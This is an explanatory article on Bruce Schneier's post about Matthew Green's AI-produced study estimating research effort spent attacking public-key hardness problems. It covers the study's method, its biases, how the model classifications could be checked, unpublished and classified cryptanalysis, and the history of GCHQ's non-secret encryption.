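# Bruce Schneier's post on measuring human cryptanalysis effort

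## What Schneier posted, and the background needed to follow it

Cryptanalysis is the study of how to break ciphers and digital-signature schemes, or show that they are weaker than their designers claimed. On 15 October 2026, the security writer Bruce Schneier published a blog post, *Measuring Human Cryptanalysis Effort*, that links to a website by the cryptographer Matthew Green. A study on the site, *How hard have we looked?* (2026), estimates how much public research has gone into attacking each of the mathematical problems that public-key encryption relies on.

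In the post, Schneier wrote one sentence of introduction, quoted the study's abstract in full, and added four sentences of comment. His own words total about seventy.

According to the abstract, the study selects papers that attack a relevant problem from roughly sixteen thousand candidates. It then converts them into "research-allocation years", a unit inferred from the share of each researcher's publications on a topic. By this measure, the lattice problems behind the newest encryption standards have only recently overtaken the elliptic-curve problem behind much of today's web security. Two of Anthropic's AI models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, ran the analysis and wrote the text, with contributions from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Green set the questions, made the main decisions about method and oversaw the rest.

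Most of Schneier's comment warns about the limits of the analysis. He wrote that it has many caveats and spelled out one, that it leaves out unpublished work, such as academic cryptanalysis that never led to a paper and the cryptanalysis that intelligence agencies do in secret. He still called the study "a good first stab" at a metric of this sort. He did not discuss the study's figures or the fact that AI models had produced them. A reader signing as Morley raised the use of AI in the comments and wanted Green to explain what overseeing the work had involved.

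Schneier's introductory sentence is also a little imprecise. He described the site as an estimate of "cryptanalyst-hours", but the study has no records of hours worked, and according to its abstract, the estimates may substantially overstate the time researchers spent.

The post is one of several by Schneier on the same theme. In July, he wrote about a benchmark for AI systems in *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026), and the October post's title is the human counterpart of that one. The October post recommends work by Green, with whom Schneier had disagreed only a day earlier, in *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis* (2026), about how far AI will outdo human cryptanalysts. Green was the more pessimistic of the two.

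Both men have designed cryptography and found faults in other people's. Schneier lectures in public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School and the University of Toronto's Munk School, and has written 14 books, according to a biography from the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. *Mr. Bruce Schneier*, from Harvard's Leverett House, says his blog and newsletter have over 250,000 readers. Earlier in his career he wrote the textbook *Applied Cryptography* and designed the cipher Blowfish. His technical work is mainly on symmetric ciphers, which the study does not cover. Green is a professor at Johns Hopkins University who works on cryptography that protects users' privacy, according to Lawfare's *Matthew D. Green*. He helped develop the anonymous digital currencies Zerocoin and Zerocash, and RSA Conference's *Matthew Green* also credits him with helping to expose flaws in widely deployed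 products, including the E-ZPass road-toll system.

### Why failed attacks count as evidence

Each public-key encryption scheme rests on a hardness assumption, the unproved belief that a certain mathematical problem takes too much computation to solve. Proving that no fast method exists for finding a number's prime factors, for example, would also settle P versus NP, a famous open question in computer science. In a 2018 essay that he quoted again in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (2026), Schneier counted proving such assumptions among the great open problems of the field.

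Ciphers that don't rest on a single clean problem are in the same position. Schneier and six other cryptographers and computer scientists wrote a report on key lengths, *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996). They observed that there is no definitive way to look at a cipher and determine whether it has a shortcut.

The remaining evidence that an algorithm is secure is the record of people trying and failing to break it. Schneier's best-known remark on the subject, which he collected with its forerunners in *Schneier's Law*, is that anyone can create an algorithm that he himself cannot break. Creating one that nobody else can break is hard, and he thinks the only way to show that someone has done so is for the best cryptographers available to analyze the algorithm for years. Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement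 with OpenAI on 5 December, gave the same principle, that systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them, as a reason for testing AI models on cryptography. Standards bodies apply it by holding competitions in which designers submit schemes and other researchers attack them. Bernstein (2024) notes in *Cryptographic Competitions* that these are widely regarded as the safest way to choose an algorithm.

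However, no number of failed attacks can prove a hardness assumption, because a single later attack could still refute it. SIKE, a scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, got through the early rounds of a US government competition before researchers broke it in 2022 with about an hour of computing on an ordinary PC.

A cipher may also remain unbroken because nobody has examined it. In *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, Schneier pointed out that a competent cryptanalyst can break most amateur designs after a short review, and that in most cases nobody examines the survivors again. He described a client who insisted on designing his own algorithm, which Schneier's firm, Counterpane, broke in a day. The client fixed it, and Counterpane broke the new version in two days. If Counterpane had stopped after an afternoon, the client could truthfully have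 said that professionals had examined his cipher without breaking it.

The statement "no one has broken this" therefore means little until one knows how hard people have tried, and cryptographers have mostly judged this by impression. In his newsletter *Crypto-Gram* (1999), Schneier wrote that no home-made algorithm could receive the "hundreds of thousands of hours of cryptanalysis" that DES and RSA had seen. He gave no source or method for the figure. At 2,000 working hours a year, it would come to between 100 and 450 years of full-time work, and it combines two systems with quite different histories. The study he linked to 27 years later is an attempt to replace such remarks with a count for each problem.

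Green had his own reason to want one. The internet is partway through a move from older public-key schemes to new ones that rest on less familiar problems. In July 2026, Green argued that AI could hardly have become good at cryptanalysis at a better time (reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, 2026). In the best case, he thought, the new problems survive the extra attacks and people gain real confidence in them. He also allowed that AI might undermine all of them.

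### The problems under attack

In symmetric cryptography, both sides share one secret key, so whoever can encrypt can also decrypt. AES is the standard example. The difficulty is getting the key to both sides. In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt with a key that its owner has published, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt. The holder can also use the private key to make digital signatures, which anyone can check with the public key. A web browser starts a secure connection by using public-key methods to check the site's identity and agree on a secret key with it, then uses a symmetric cipher for the rest of the connection.

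The two kinds of encryption fail differently. Ian Cassels, a wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park, described cryptography as a mixture of "mathematics and muddle" in which the muddle stops an opponent from turning the mathematics against its user. AES is mostly muddle, as *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) explains, whereas public-key schemes have a lot of mathematical structure that a new discovery might exploit. They need this structure because the private key has to undo exactly what the public key did. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (AI Frontiers, 2026) explains at length that there are many ways to scramble data thoroughly but only a few structures that make that kind of reversal possible. This is why a study of public-key encryption needs only a handful of problems.

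Factoring is the oldest of the problems in the study and serves as a benchmark for the others. Multiplying 101 by 113 to get 11,413 takes a moment, but finding the two primes from 11,413 takes longer, and the gap grows quickly as the numbers get larger. RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced in 1977, uses numbers of 600 digits or more. It is still used to sign many of the certificates that prove websites' identities.

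The elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem (ECDLP) concerns the points on a curve with an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, where the coordinates are whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime. A rule for adding two points gives a third point on the same curve. Adding together k copies of a public starting point G gives the public key Q, and k is the private key. Given k, a computer can reach Q in a few hundred steps by repeated doubling, even when k has 77 digits. The ECDLP is to recover k from G and Q. The curve P-256 is among the most widely used systems of any kind on the internet, particularly in web certificates. However, Martin (2026) reported in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate* that, starting in March 2027, Google plans to have its Chrome browser warn users away from certain certificates that depend on P-256.

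A lattice is a regular grid of points, and the typical lattice problem is to find the grid point nearest to a given spot. This is easy to do by eye in two dimensions, but no known method is efficient in several hundred. The version used in encryption resembles the simultaneous equations taught in school. Elimination easily solves a pair such as 4x + 7y = 29 and 3x + 2y = 12, giving x = 2 and y = 3. The encryption version has hundreds of unknowns, arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed number, and a small random error in each right-hand side. Elimination fails there because combining the equations also combines and magnifies the errors. The coefficients are random in the plain form of the problem and follow a repeating algebraic pattern in the structured form. The pattern makes keys much smaller but might also help an attacker.

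The US standards ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures, use structured lattices. Both are post-quantum schemes, which are public-key schemes designed to resist quantum computers. Those computers would break both RSA and elliptic curves. ML-KEM is already widely used alongside an elliptic curve in a combination called X25519MLKEM768, and an eavesdropper would have to break both parts to defeat it. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, quotes a description of this combination as the most widely available option of its kind.

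Syndrome decoding comes from error-correcting codes, which add redundant bits to a message so that a receiver can repair damage. A code might require certain groups of bits to each contain an even number of ones. If a few bits flip, some of the groups become odd. The list of odd groups is the syndrome, and the problem is to work out from it which few bits changed. Someone who knows the code's hidden design can do this quickly, but to everyone else the code looks random. The McEliece encryption scheme, which is nearly 50 years old, is based on such codes. Code-based schemes are used far less in everyday life than the other three families. In August 2026, researchers published an AI-assisted attack on McEliece, and preliminary estimates of the computation it needs fell below the US government's security thresholds.

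### Bits of work, and two meanings of "broken"

Cryptographers measure the work an attack takes in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of operations it needs. An attack of 1,024 operations takes 10 bits of work, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Each additional bit doubles the work, so ten more multiply it by about a thousand. A machine that performs a billion operations a second would finish 40 bits of work in 18 minutes, 50 bits in 13 days, and 60 bits in 37 years.

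Most systems in use aim at about 128 bits of security. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, recorded the common conjecture that AES with a 128-bit key, P-256, and RSA with a 3,072-bit key all reach that level. The key lengths differ because the best known attacks differ. An attacker can do little better against AES than try every key. Elliptic curves such as P-256 need keys twice as long to allow for a general-purpose shortcut, and RSA needs much longer keys still because mathematicians have found good methods of factoring. A security level therefore depends on the best public attack, and a new one can suddenly lower it. Bernstein and Lange said explicitly that the conjecture rested on extensive cryptanalysis that seemed to have settled down. The conjecture is now in doubt for P-256. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the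 NSA Advisory*, inferred from the wording of a US government warning that curves of this size are probably weaker than people thought.

Cryptographers call an attack a break if it shows only that a cipher is "weaker than people thought". Schneier's *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis* (*Cryptologia*, January 2000) gives the example of a cipher that should take 2¹²⁸ encryptions to defeat by trying every key. An attack that needs 2¹¹⁰ is a break, because it takes fewer encryptions by a factor of 2¹⁸, or about 260,000. Yet a million of the machines imagined above would need some 41 billion years to carry it out, about three times the age of the universe. An attack may also require impossible quantities of data or storage, or work only against a simplified version of the cipher, and still merit publication. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic announced an attack on a cut-down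 form of AES. It requires 2¹⁰⁵ pieces of data, a number with 32 digits, which the security engineer Jon Callas (2026), in *Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms*, said was "not going to happen in our space-time continuum".

In ordinary speech, a cipher is broken when somebody can read its messages. Schneier has repeatedly had to remind his readers that the technical sense is different, most recently when rumours about elliptic curves spread in December 2026. Designers leave a margin so that a break in the technical sense does not let anyone read messages. How far that margin can be trusted depends on how fast attacks improve.

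Conversely, an attacker can read messages without breaking any cipher. In the 1990s Microsoft put a known encryption algorithm into its software for private network connections, but used it in a way that cancelled the protection. Schneier recounted this after Counterpane had published the flaws, which were in Microsoft's use of the algorithm rather than in the algorithm itself.

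## Evidence from publications: how the study turns papers into years of research

Counterpane's analysis of Microsoft's software exposed serious flaws, but none were in the encryption algorithm, so it should add nothing to a count of the effort spent attacking that algorithm. The AI models that carried out *How hard have we looked?* had to separate attacks on algorithms from attacks on the software that uses them, across thousands of papers. For example, a paper on recovering an RSA key by timing a computer's memory describes an attack on RSA software and is not evidence of how hard factoring is.

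The study infers human effort from papers because several large databases record papers, while hardly anyone records effort. Heninger (2024), in *On Incentives and Cryptanalysis*, described cryptographic research as a process whose inputs were funding, human effort and coffee, and whose outputs were papers, trained students and a vetted set of algorithms and parameters for the world to use. In these terms, the study infers an input from an output, and most of the doubts about its figures concern that inference. Even a perfect list of papers would not measure effort.

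### From 16,000 candidates to 2,877 items

The models gathered papers from four databases. IACR ePrint is the archive where cryptographers post their papers, often before a journal or conference has accepted them. DBLP lists publications in computer science, zbMATH lists those in mathematics, and OpenAlex is meant to cover research in every field. Keyword screening left roughly sixteen thousand candidates, which the models classified using written rules for deciding whether a paper counts and which problem it attacks. A second pass reviewed the included papers, the borderline cases, and a sample of the excluded papers. The main analysis uses 2,877 items, about 18 percent of the candidates.

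A paper that the keywords miss never reaches the rubric. Older work is especially at risk, because mathematicians studied factoring and lattices before cryptographers had settled on terminology. In 1982 Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published the method that many of today's lattice attacks build on, in a paper called "Factoring polynomials with rational coefficients". A search for lattice cryptanalysis could easily miss that title, and a search for factoring could match it for the wrong reason.

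Most of the candidates are irrelevant, so even a low error rate in classification could let in many irrelevant ones. About 13,000 candidates ended up outside the main analysis. If the first pass had wrongly accepted one in twenty of them, some 650 papers would have got in by mistake, equal to more than a fifth of the final corpus. Reviewing every included paper is a sensible remedy. Wrong exclusions are harder to catch. If the models had missed one relevant paper in twenty, about 150 would be lost among the 13,000, and a random sample of 200 exclusions would turn up only two or three of them. That would be enough to show that the models missed relevant papers, but far too few to show whether they missed papers on lattices more often than papers on elliptic curves.

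For a comparison between problems, this last question matters more than the error rate. Losing 5 percent of the papers on each problem would leave the ratio between them unchanged, but the rubric could change the ratio if one literature has more borderline papers than the other. A paper proposing a new lattice scheme normally includes a section estimating how much computation the known attacks would need to break it. That section involves some cryptanalysis, though the paper's purpose is to build something. Researchers have proposed a great many lattice schemes in the past decade and have had less reason to propose new elliptic-curve ones, so counting such papers generously would raise the total for lattices more than the total for elliptic curves.

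Some papers deal with more than one problem, and the study splits these between the totals. If the split is even, a paper on lattices and elliptic curves adds half an item to each. Counting it once under both headings instead would make the totals add up to more than the number of papers. The choice probably makes little difference here. If 100 papers dealt only with lattices, 60 only with elliptic curves and 20 with both, splitting would give 110 to 70, a ratio of 1.57, and double counting would give 120 to 80, a ratio of 1.5. An even split ignores how much of the paper each problem takes up, so two paragraphs on elliptic curves at the end of a long lattice paper would count for as much as the other thirty pages.

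The databases also cover some periods better than others. IACR ePrint has little from before the late 1990s, by which time researchers had been attacking RSA for two decades and elliptic-curve cryptography for one. They published that early work in journals, conference volumes and technical reports, some of which no database lists in full. Most research on modern lattice encryption dates from after 2005, when posting a preprint had become normal. A recent paper may also appear as a preprint, a conference paper and a journal article, and would be counted more than once unless the models matched the versions. Both effects overstate the work done on newer problems relative to older ones.

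Readers can restrict the study's chart of papers to ePrint and DBLP to see whether the result depends on the two broader databases. This doesn't select for correct or peer-reviewed papers. And if all four databases lack the same old technical reports, comparing them won't reveal the gap.

### From papers to people

The study points out that counting papers treats a two-page note and a ten-year research programme alike. This is less of a problem for other uses of the literature. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026), for example, ranks open problems in mathematics by importance, based on how often papers mention them. A mention takes only a sentence to write, so it is a reasonable sign of a problem's fame but a poor sign of the time spent on it. To estimate effort, the cryptanalysis study looks at the people who wrote the papers.

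The study's author map groups 7,613 authorships (one person's name on one paper) into about 3,240 people. If all the authorships come from the 2,877 items in the main analysis, the average item has between two and three authors, and the average person appears on between two and three items. Since some specialists have written dozens of papers on these problems, most of the others must have written only one or two.

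The study estimates the share of each person's publications over a moving five-year window that dealt with a given problem. That share is the person's contribution for the year, measured in research-allocation years. For example, two people who each devote half of their publications to a problem together contribute one research-allocation year.

If four of an author's ten papers over five years are on lattices, the author's lattice share is 4 ÷ 10, or 0.4. The author adds 0.4 of a research-allocation year to one year's lattice total. If the share stays the same for five years, the author adds a total of two research-allocation years.

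Now suppose the author is a professor who spends 40 percent of working time on research and the rest on teaching and administration. If the research time divides in the same way as the papers, the author spent 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, of each year on lattices. In a working year of 2,000 hours, that is 320 hours, while the estimate taken literally implies 800. The estimate is 2.5 times too high, even though every paper is in the database and under the right heading.

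Besides teaching, the study mentions other employment, short projects and work that left no record as causes. The extreme case is someone who rarely publishes. An engineer whose only paper in five years was on lattices has a lattice share of 100 percent, and would be credited with five years of full-time work for what might have been a summer project.

To limit this, the study assumes a minimum publication rate. If the minimum were one paper a year, the calculation could treat the engineer as having written at least five papers in the window, and the share would fall from 1 to 0.2. With a minimum of two papers a year, it would fall to 0.1. The choice of minimum must affect the totals considerably, since so many of the 3,240 people have only one or two papers in the corpus. It is also a guess about what people do when they are not publishing, and the study acknowledges that it does not measure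 hours.

The study also gives a career-adjusted version of the estimate, which multiplies each share by the fraction of time that people at that career stage are assumed to spend on research. If the fraction for professors were a half, the share of the author in the example would drop from 0.4 to 0.2, which is closer to the true 0.16 but still too high. Nobody has checked these fractions against researchers' records of their time. When the study has no career data for an author, it assumes a fixed amount of effort per paper, which brings back the problem the author map was meant to solve.

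The adjustment matters much less for comparing two problems than for estimating the years spent on either, so the ratios are more reliable than the numbers of years. If everyone spent half their time on research, halving all the shares would halve both totals and leave the ratio unchanged. The ratio changes only if the people working on the two problems spend different fractions of their time on research. Suppose that lattices had 170 unadjusted years and elliptic curves 100, and that the lattice researchers included more doctoral students, who have more time for research. With research fractions of 0.6 for lattices and 0.5 for elliptic curves, the ratio would rise from 1.7 to about 2. If the students were working on elliptic curves instead, it would fall to about 1.4. Anything that depends on the years themselves, such as the study's inference budgets, is subject to the full overstatement.

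The author map has flaws, but it handles changes in publishing rates better than a paper count does. If cryptographers now wrote twice as many papers a year as they did in the 1990s, effort measured by counting papers would double even if nobody were working harder. Each author's share of lattice papers would stay the same, because their lattice papers and total papers would both have doubled. One person also can't contribute more than one year of research per calendar year, however many papers they sign. However, a paper counts towards the share of everyone who signed it, including a fifth author who did very little.

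#### When the map gets people wrong

The calculation depends on knowing which papers belong to which person, and the study reports that some identities remain unresolved. Mistakes in matching papers to people can make the estimate too high or too low, depending on the type.

One mistake is to split a person in two. Suppose the author with four lattice papers out of ten sometimes signs with a full first name and sometimes with an initial. The map might then contain one person with three lattice papers out of four and another with one out of six. Their shares, 0.75 and 0.17, add up to 0.92, more than double the correct 0.4. Splitting can never lower the total, because the correct share is an average of the two partial shares, weighted by the number of papers, and so can't be larger than their sum.

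The other mistake is to merge two people with the same name. If a lattice specialist with four papers, all on lattices, is merged with a chemist with sixteen, the combined person has a lattice share of 4 ÷ 20. The specialist's contribution falls from 1 to 0.2, and merging can never raise the total.

Either mistake may be more common in some fields than in others, which could skew the comparison. Romanised Chinese names are especially easy to merge, because different names often look identical in Latin letters. If researchers with such names have written a larger share of the recent lattice literature than of the older work on elliptic curves, merging would lower the lattice total. This would counteract the bias from the databases, but the totals don't show which effect is larger.

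### What the count shows

The study's main estimate is that lattices have received 1.7 times as many research-allocation years as the ECDLP. Other counting methods and sources give ratios from about 1.3 to 2.6. Lattices have received more in all the main cumulative views.

The range from 1.3 to 2.6 shows how the ratio varied across models with different assumptions, such as counting papers instead of people. According to the study, it is not a confidence interval, which would describe the error to expect from drawing a random sample. Changing other assumptions could move the ratio outside the range, and so could correcting a fault that all the models share, such as missing early reports on elliptic curves that appear in no database.

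At a ratio of 1.7, such a fault would put elliptic curves back in front only if the study missed more than 70 percent as much elliptic-curve research as it found, assuming it missed nothing on lattices. At 1.3, the lowest ratio, it would have to miss more than 30 percent as much. The larger gap seems unlikely because the subject began in 1985 and most of its literature appeared in well-indexed journals and conferences. The smaller gap is more plausible, so the lead of lattices is probably real but could be small.

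The study's stated aim was to compare scrutiny by order of magnitude, for example to show whether one problem had received ten times as much as another. By that standard, lattices and the ECDLP have received about the same amount, since the whole range from 1.3 to 2.6 is well inside a factor of ten. The method was not meant to detect smaller differences, such as whether lattices are slightly ahead, although the abstract gives that question more prominence than anything else.

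The date of the crossover is just as sensitive to the choice of measure. Lattices passed the ECDLP in cumulative papers in 2017 and in cumulative research-allocation years in 2019. One possible reason is that productive authors have more effect on the paper count. A researcher who writes ten papers in five years, all on lattices, adds ten papers but no more years than a colleague who writes five in the same period, all on elliptic curves. The five-year window also blurs the timing, since it spreads a burst of papers over several years. A two-year difference is too small to support a strong conclusion.

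Even so, the later date means that much of the scrutiny that makes lattices look well studied is recent, which the study's headline ratio does not show. The two totals were equal in 2019, and the elliptic-curve total cannot have shrunk since then. The lattice total is now 1.7 times the elliptic-curve total, so at least 0.7 parts in 1.7 of the lattice effort, or about 41 percent, came after the crossover and is less than eight years old. The proportion is higher if work on elliptic curves continued.

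The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) competition for post-quantum schemes probably accounts for a good part of this recent work. It drew 82 submissions from 278 people in 25 countries, according to *Cryptography by the Numbers*, a page at the Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology. NIST accepted 69 as meeting its requirements, and 64 remained in the competition at its first conference on them in April 2018. Every team then had a reason to attack the others' schemes, many of which used lattices. But the competition can't be the main reason that lattices caught up. Submissions were due at the end of November 2017. Lattices passed the ECDLP that year, and almost all the papers in their total were written earlier.

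Two older problems, factoring and the finite-field discrete logarithm problem, together still lead lattices in accumulated research-allocation years. The finite-field problem is the ancestor of the ECDLP. It uses multiplication that wraps around at a large prime instead of the addition of points on a curve, and the task is to find how many times someone has multiplied a number by itself. Combining the two problems makes sense because the best attacks on both use much the same mathematics, but the combined total does not show that factoring would lead on its own. The databases are weakest for the early decades, when much of this research took place, so the lead is more likely to be too small than too large.

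The lattice total also combines research on plain lattices with research on the structured ones that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. A better general method for finding short distances in a grid would threaten both, so it is reasonable to count the search for one towards both. But only part of the research has looked for ways to exploit the repeating pattern that makes structured lattices different, so the total for all lattices overstates how hard researchers have looked for a weakness specific to ML-KEM. The ECDLP total has a milder version of the same problem, since some papers attack special curves that nobody uses and have little bearing on P-256.

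### The few people who counted hours

Measuring the "cryptanalyst-hours" that Schneier wrote of would require knowing how long people spent looking for attacks, including the weeks that led nowhere. The study instead measures what share of their papers they devoted to a subject. A cryptographer who spent 1,500 hours on lattices in a year and one who spent 150 would each contribute one research-allocation year if they published on nothing else and published often enough to clear the minimum rate. Multiplying the study's totals by 2,000 therefore wouldn't measure the hours people worked.

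Cryptographers have occasionally stated how much time they spent on analysis, usually when presenting a cipher of their own. The best early example is the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government was about to adopt in 1976. That September, 42 people from government, industry and universities met at the National Bureau of Standards to look for weaknesses in it. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) records that participants asked how much testing the algorithm had undergone. Its designer answered that 17 man-years had gone into the analysis, named five consultants who had helped, and said they had found no shortcuts.

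At 2,000 hours a year, the designer's 17 man-years is 34,000 hours. That would be only a small part of the "hundreds of thousands of hours" Schneier mentioned in 1999, but the two figures don't conflict, because his covered RSA as well as DES and another two decades of research.

A study of publications would have captured little of those 17 years. The designers had agreed not to publish some of their criteria because these matched criteria the government had classified. People at the workshop said outsiders could check the algorithm more easily if the criteria were public. They still agreed that the government should adopt DES while work continued on proving or disproving its strength. According to Branstad and colleagues, nobody suggested who should do that work or who should pay for it.

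Schneier gave another figure for Twofish, a cipher he and five colleagues designed for the competition that produced AES. In *The Twofish Encryption Algorithm*, Schneier (1998) wrote that they had spent "over 1000 man-hours" trying to break it. Twofish scrambles its input by repeating a similar step, called a round, 16 times. The team's best attack on the ordinary cipher worked against a version with only five rounds. Schneier added that, as a designer, he was the person least qualified to judge its security.

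Twofish is a symmetric cipher, so it falls outside the study, but the figure allows a rough comparison between the study's unit and stated time. A thousand hours is half a working year, or about 170 hours for each of the six designers. If each had devoted a quarter of that year's publications to Twofish, the study's method would give a total of a year and a half, three times what they said they spent. The two would agree only if Twofish made up about 8 percent of each designer's output that year.

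This comparison is only rough, because the stated hours cover cryptanalysis alone, whereas a paper on a new cipher also reports the work of designing it. The hours also stop in 1998, but Schneier on Security's *Papers in the Category "Twofish"* lists four more technical reports and a conference paper that members of the team wrote between March 1999 and April 2000. Two of these five have one author each and two have all six. Nobody seems to have said how many hours went into these five.

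Both figures also came from people with something to promote. A designer who says "17 man-years" wants to reassure the audience, and neither the report on DES nor the article on Twofish explains how anyone counted the time. Both figures are still closer to records of time than anything in the study. A modest survey would help more than either figure. If fifty researchers on lattices and fifty on elliptic curves estimated how they had divided their last five years, Green could compare their answers with the shares the author map gives them. Their memories would be imperfect, but the survey would show whether the overstatement is closer to a factor of two or a factor of ten, and whether it is the same in both fields.

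### Whether to trust a count made by AI models

All the difficulties so far would also have arisen if graduate students, rather than AI, had done the counting with the same databases and rubric. In the comments on Schneier's post, though, Morley objected to the use of AI itself, saying it left readers unable to tell how accurate the results were. Morley also complained that Green had credited the models as if they were people.

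Clive Robinson, another commenter, replied that the same had always been true of work by humans. People make mistakes, and some distort the truth for their own advantage, which is why science and engineering have a review process. In cryptanalysis, researchers have announced attacks with serious errors in their estimates of the resources required, and some of these errors went unnoticed for years. Robinson also observed that systems with some randomness are bound to produce occasional errors, and that the usual remedy is to run them several times and average the results.

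Averaging ten runs would give a steadier answer than a single run when a model accepts a paper on some runs but not on others. It would not correct a consistent mistake, such as classifying papers on a special family of curves as being about the ECDLP in general, because the model would repeat it in all ten runs. The second pass over the corpus has the same limitation if models carried it out too, because two models with similar training may misclassify the same papers in the same way.

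Robinson's reply is correct, but it doesn't answer Morley's question. If all work needs review, readers need to know what review this work received. According to the abstract, Green oversaw it, which could mean that he read several hundred classifications and challenged the models' answers on the difficult ones, or that he read the finished page and found it plausible. The abstract doesn't specify how many papers he checked or how often he disagreed with the models' classifications.

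The study is labelled "automated analysis" and "working draft", with data as of 9 October, six days before Schneier's post. Readers can check it to some extent, because it links to a methodology page and to a repository under Green's name on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the underlying data is available for most of the charts.

The division of labour was clearer in another AI-run project, published in August. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to search for flaws in published cryptographic schemes. The agents produced many candidate flaws, most of them wrong, and their output never counted as evidence. Each candidate had to come with a concrete example of the failure, a control test to rule out a false alarm, and the code and records needed to repeat the run. A researcher then decided whether it was a break, a lesser defect, or only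 a gap in what the scheme's designers had covered. Olejnik and Naskrecki reported that eight published constructions failed, and separately listed three targets where they found no attack.

This arrangement could not have worked in full for Green's models, because the two tasks produce different kinds of answers. A short computation can often check an agent's claim that a scheme is broken, but no computation can determine whether a paper is mainly about lattices, or whether a section on attack costs makes it cryptanalysis. Two experts might reasonably disagree about such a paper. The nearest substitute for a proof is to compare the models' decisions with those of people who know the field.

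Such a check would take little work compared with the study itself. At ten minutes a paper, one person would need about 2,700 hours, or sixteen months of full-time work, to read all sixteen thousand candidates, which is presumably a large part of why nobody had done it before. Two or three cryptographers could each label a random sample of 400 candidates in under 70 hours, without seeing the models' decisions. If the models agreed with them on 90 percent of the sample, the margin of error would be about three percentage points.

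However, a simple random sample would contain only about 70 papers from the final corpus, and even fewer on elliptic curves. To test the ratio of 1.7, the cryptographers would do better to draw equal numbers of lattice and elliptic-curve candidates, including some the models rejected, and compare the error rates for the two groups. More than one cryptographer would also need to label some of the same papers, to show how often the experts agree. If they agreed with one another only 90 percent of the time, a model could not be expected to agree with them more often than that.

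## Work that left no public paper

Schneier said the count of published papers misses unpublished academic attempts and secret agency research. Checking the models' classifications would make the count more accurate, but it could not recover either kind of missing work. *How hard have we looked?* discusses classified effort separately from its figures.

When academics attack a problem, fail and write nothing, it looks less tested than it is, but if an agency succeeds and keeps it secret, the problem looks safer than it is. If outsiders learned only that an agency had spent 500 years of staff time on P-256, they could not tell whether to trust the curve more or less without also knowing the result.

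### Failed attacks that nobody wrote up

In most sciences, unpublished failures make an effect look stronger than it is. If ten teams test a drug and only the two that see an improvement publish, doctors will overestimate the drug. In cryptanalysis, though, failed attacks are the evidence for a scheme's security, so leaving them unpublished makes that evidence look weaker than it is. If ten teams attack a scheme, fail and publish nothing, the literature looks the same as if nobody had tried.

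Measuring this gap requires a list of every study that researchers began, published or not. Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits had such a list in 2014, for 221 social-science experiments run through one American survey programme. They found that researchers were 60 percentage points more likely to write up strong results than null ones. Cryptographers don't register an attack before trying it, so nobody can repeat the calculation for lattices or elliptic curves. The social-science figure can't be applied to cryptography either, because a survey experiment produces data whatever the answer, while a cryptographer may drop an attack after an afternoon on finding that the idea is wrong.

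An unsuccessful attack is more likely to be published if it produces a useful result. Lattice researchers can often report a modest improvement, since better programming or use of memory can make an attack more efficient without changing the basic method. Work on the ECDLP on a well-chosen curve has probably produced fewer such improvements. If so, a year of unsuccessful work on elliptic curves leads to fewer papers than the same amount of unsuccessful work on lattices, and the study's ratio of 1.7 overstates how much more effort lattices have received.

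The author map can also count failed work toward the wrong problem. Over five years, a researcher might spend half their time on elliptic curves without result and half on lattices, publishing five papers, all on lattices. With a minimum publication rate of one paper a year, the study would record five research-allocation years for lattices and none for elliptic curves, although the researcher spent two and a half years on each.

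Some evaluation work produces very little published writing for the time it takes. Bernstein (2022) guessed that three NIST reports on post-quantum cryptography, by 14 authors, represented around 10,000 days of work, or 60 days per page. That is 40 years of labour at 250 working days a year, but the reports would add only three to a count of papers.

People have recently tried to infer failed attempts from the absence of reported breakthroughs. After the US government warned in December 2026 about some of the cryptography in use, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin noticed that RSA was still acceptable. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), he inferred from this that AI systems had made no progress on factoring, though he allowed that they might instead have proved the problem hard. Valsorda was similarly reassured by a new, purely theoretical result on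 lattices, reasoning that the AI companies were examining ML-KEM and ML-DSA and that this was the best they had found.

Bellovin's inference is useful only if the companies tried hard to factor large numbers, because the lack of a published result looks the same whether they spent a weekend or six months on it. Valsorda's inference requires them to have published their best result on lattices. That is uncertain because, as Soghoian (2026) pointed out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the government's warning concerned other discoveries that AI companies had disclosed privately.

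### What the agencies found first

GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, had public-key cryptography before it was publicly known. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis traced his idea to a wartime Bell Telephone report. Its unknown author suggested that the person receiving a call could mask it from eavesdroppers by adding noise to the line, then subtract the noise afterwards. Ellis saw that two people might not need a shared secret key if the recipient took part in the encryption. In 1970 he proved this was possible in principle, using lookup tables far too large to build.

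Cocks (1973) described the first workable version in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, dated 20 November. It is essentially RSA, which became public more than three years later. His colleague Malcolm Williamson proposed a different scheme in January 1974 and wrote up a simpler one on 10 August 1976. The American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published almost the same method that November. GCHQ did not disclose its work until 1997, according to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article from the NSA's history centre.

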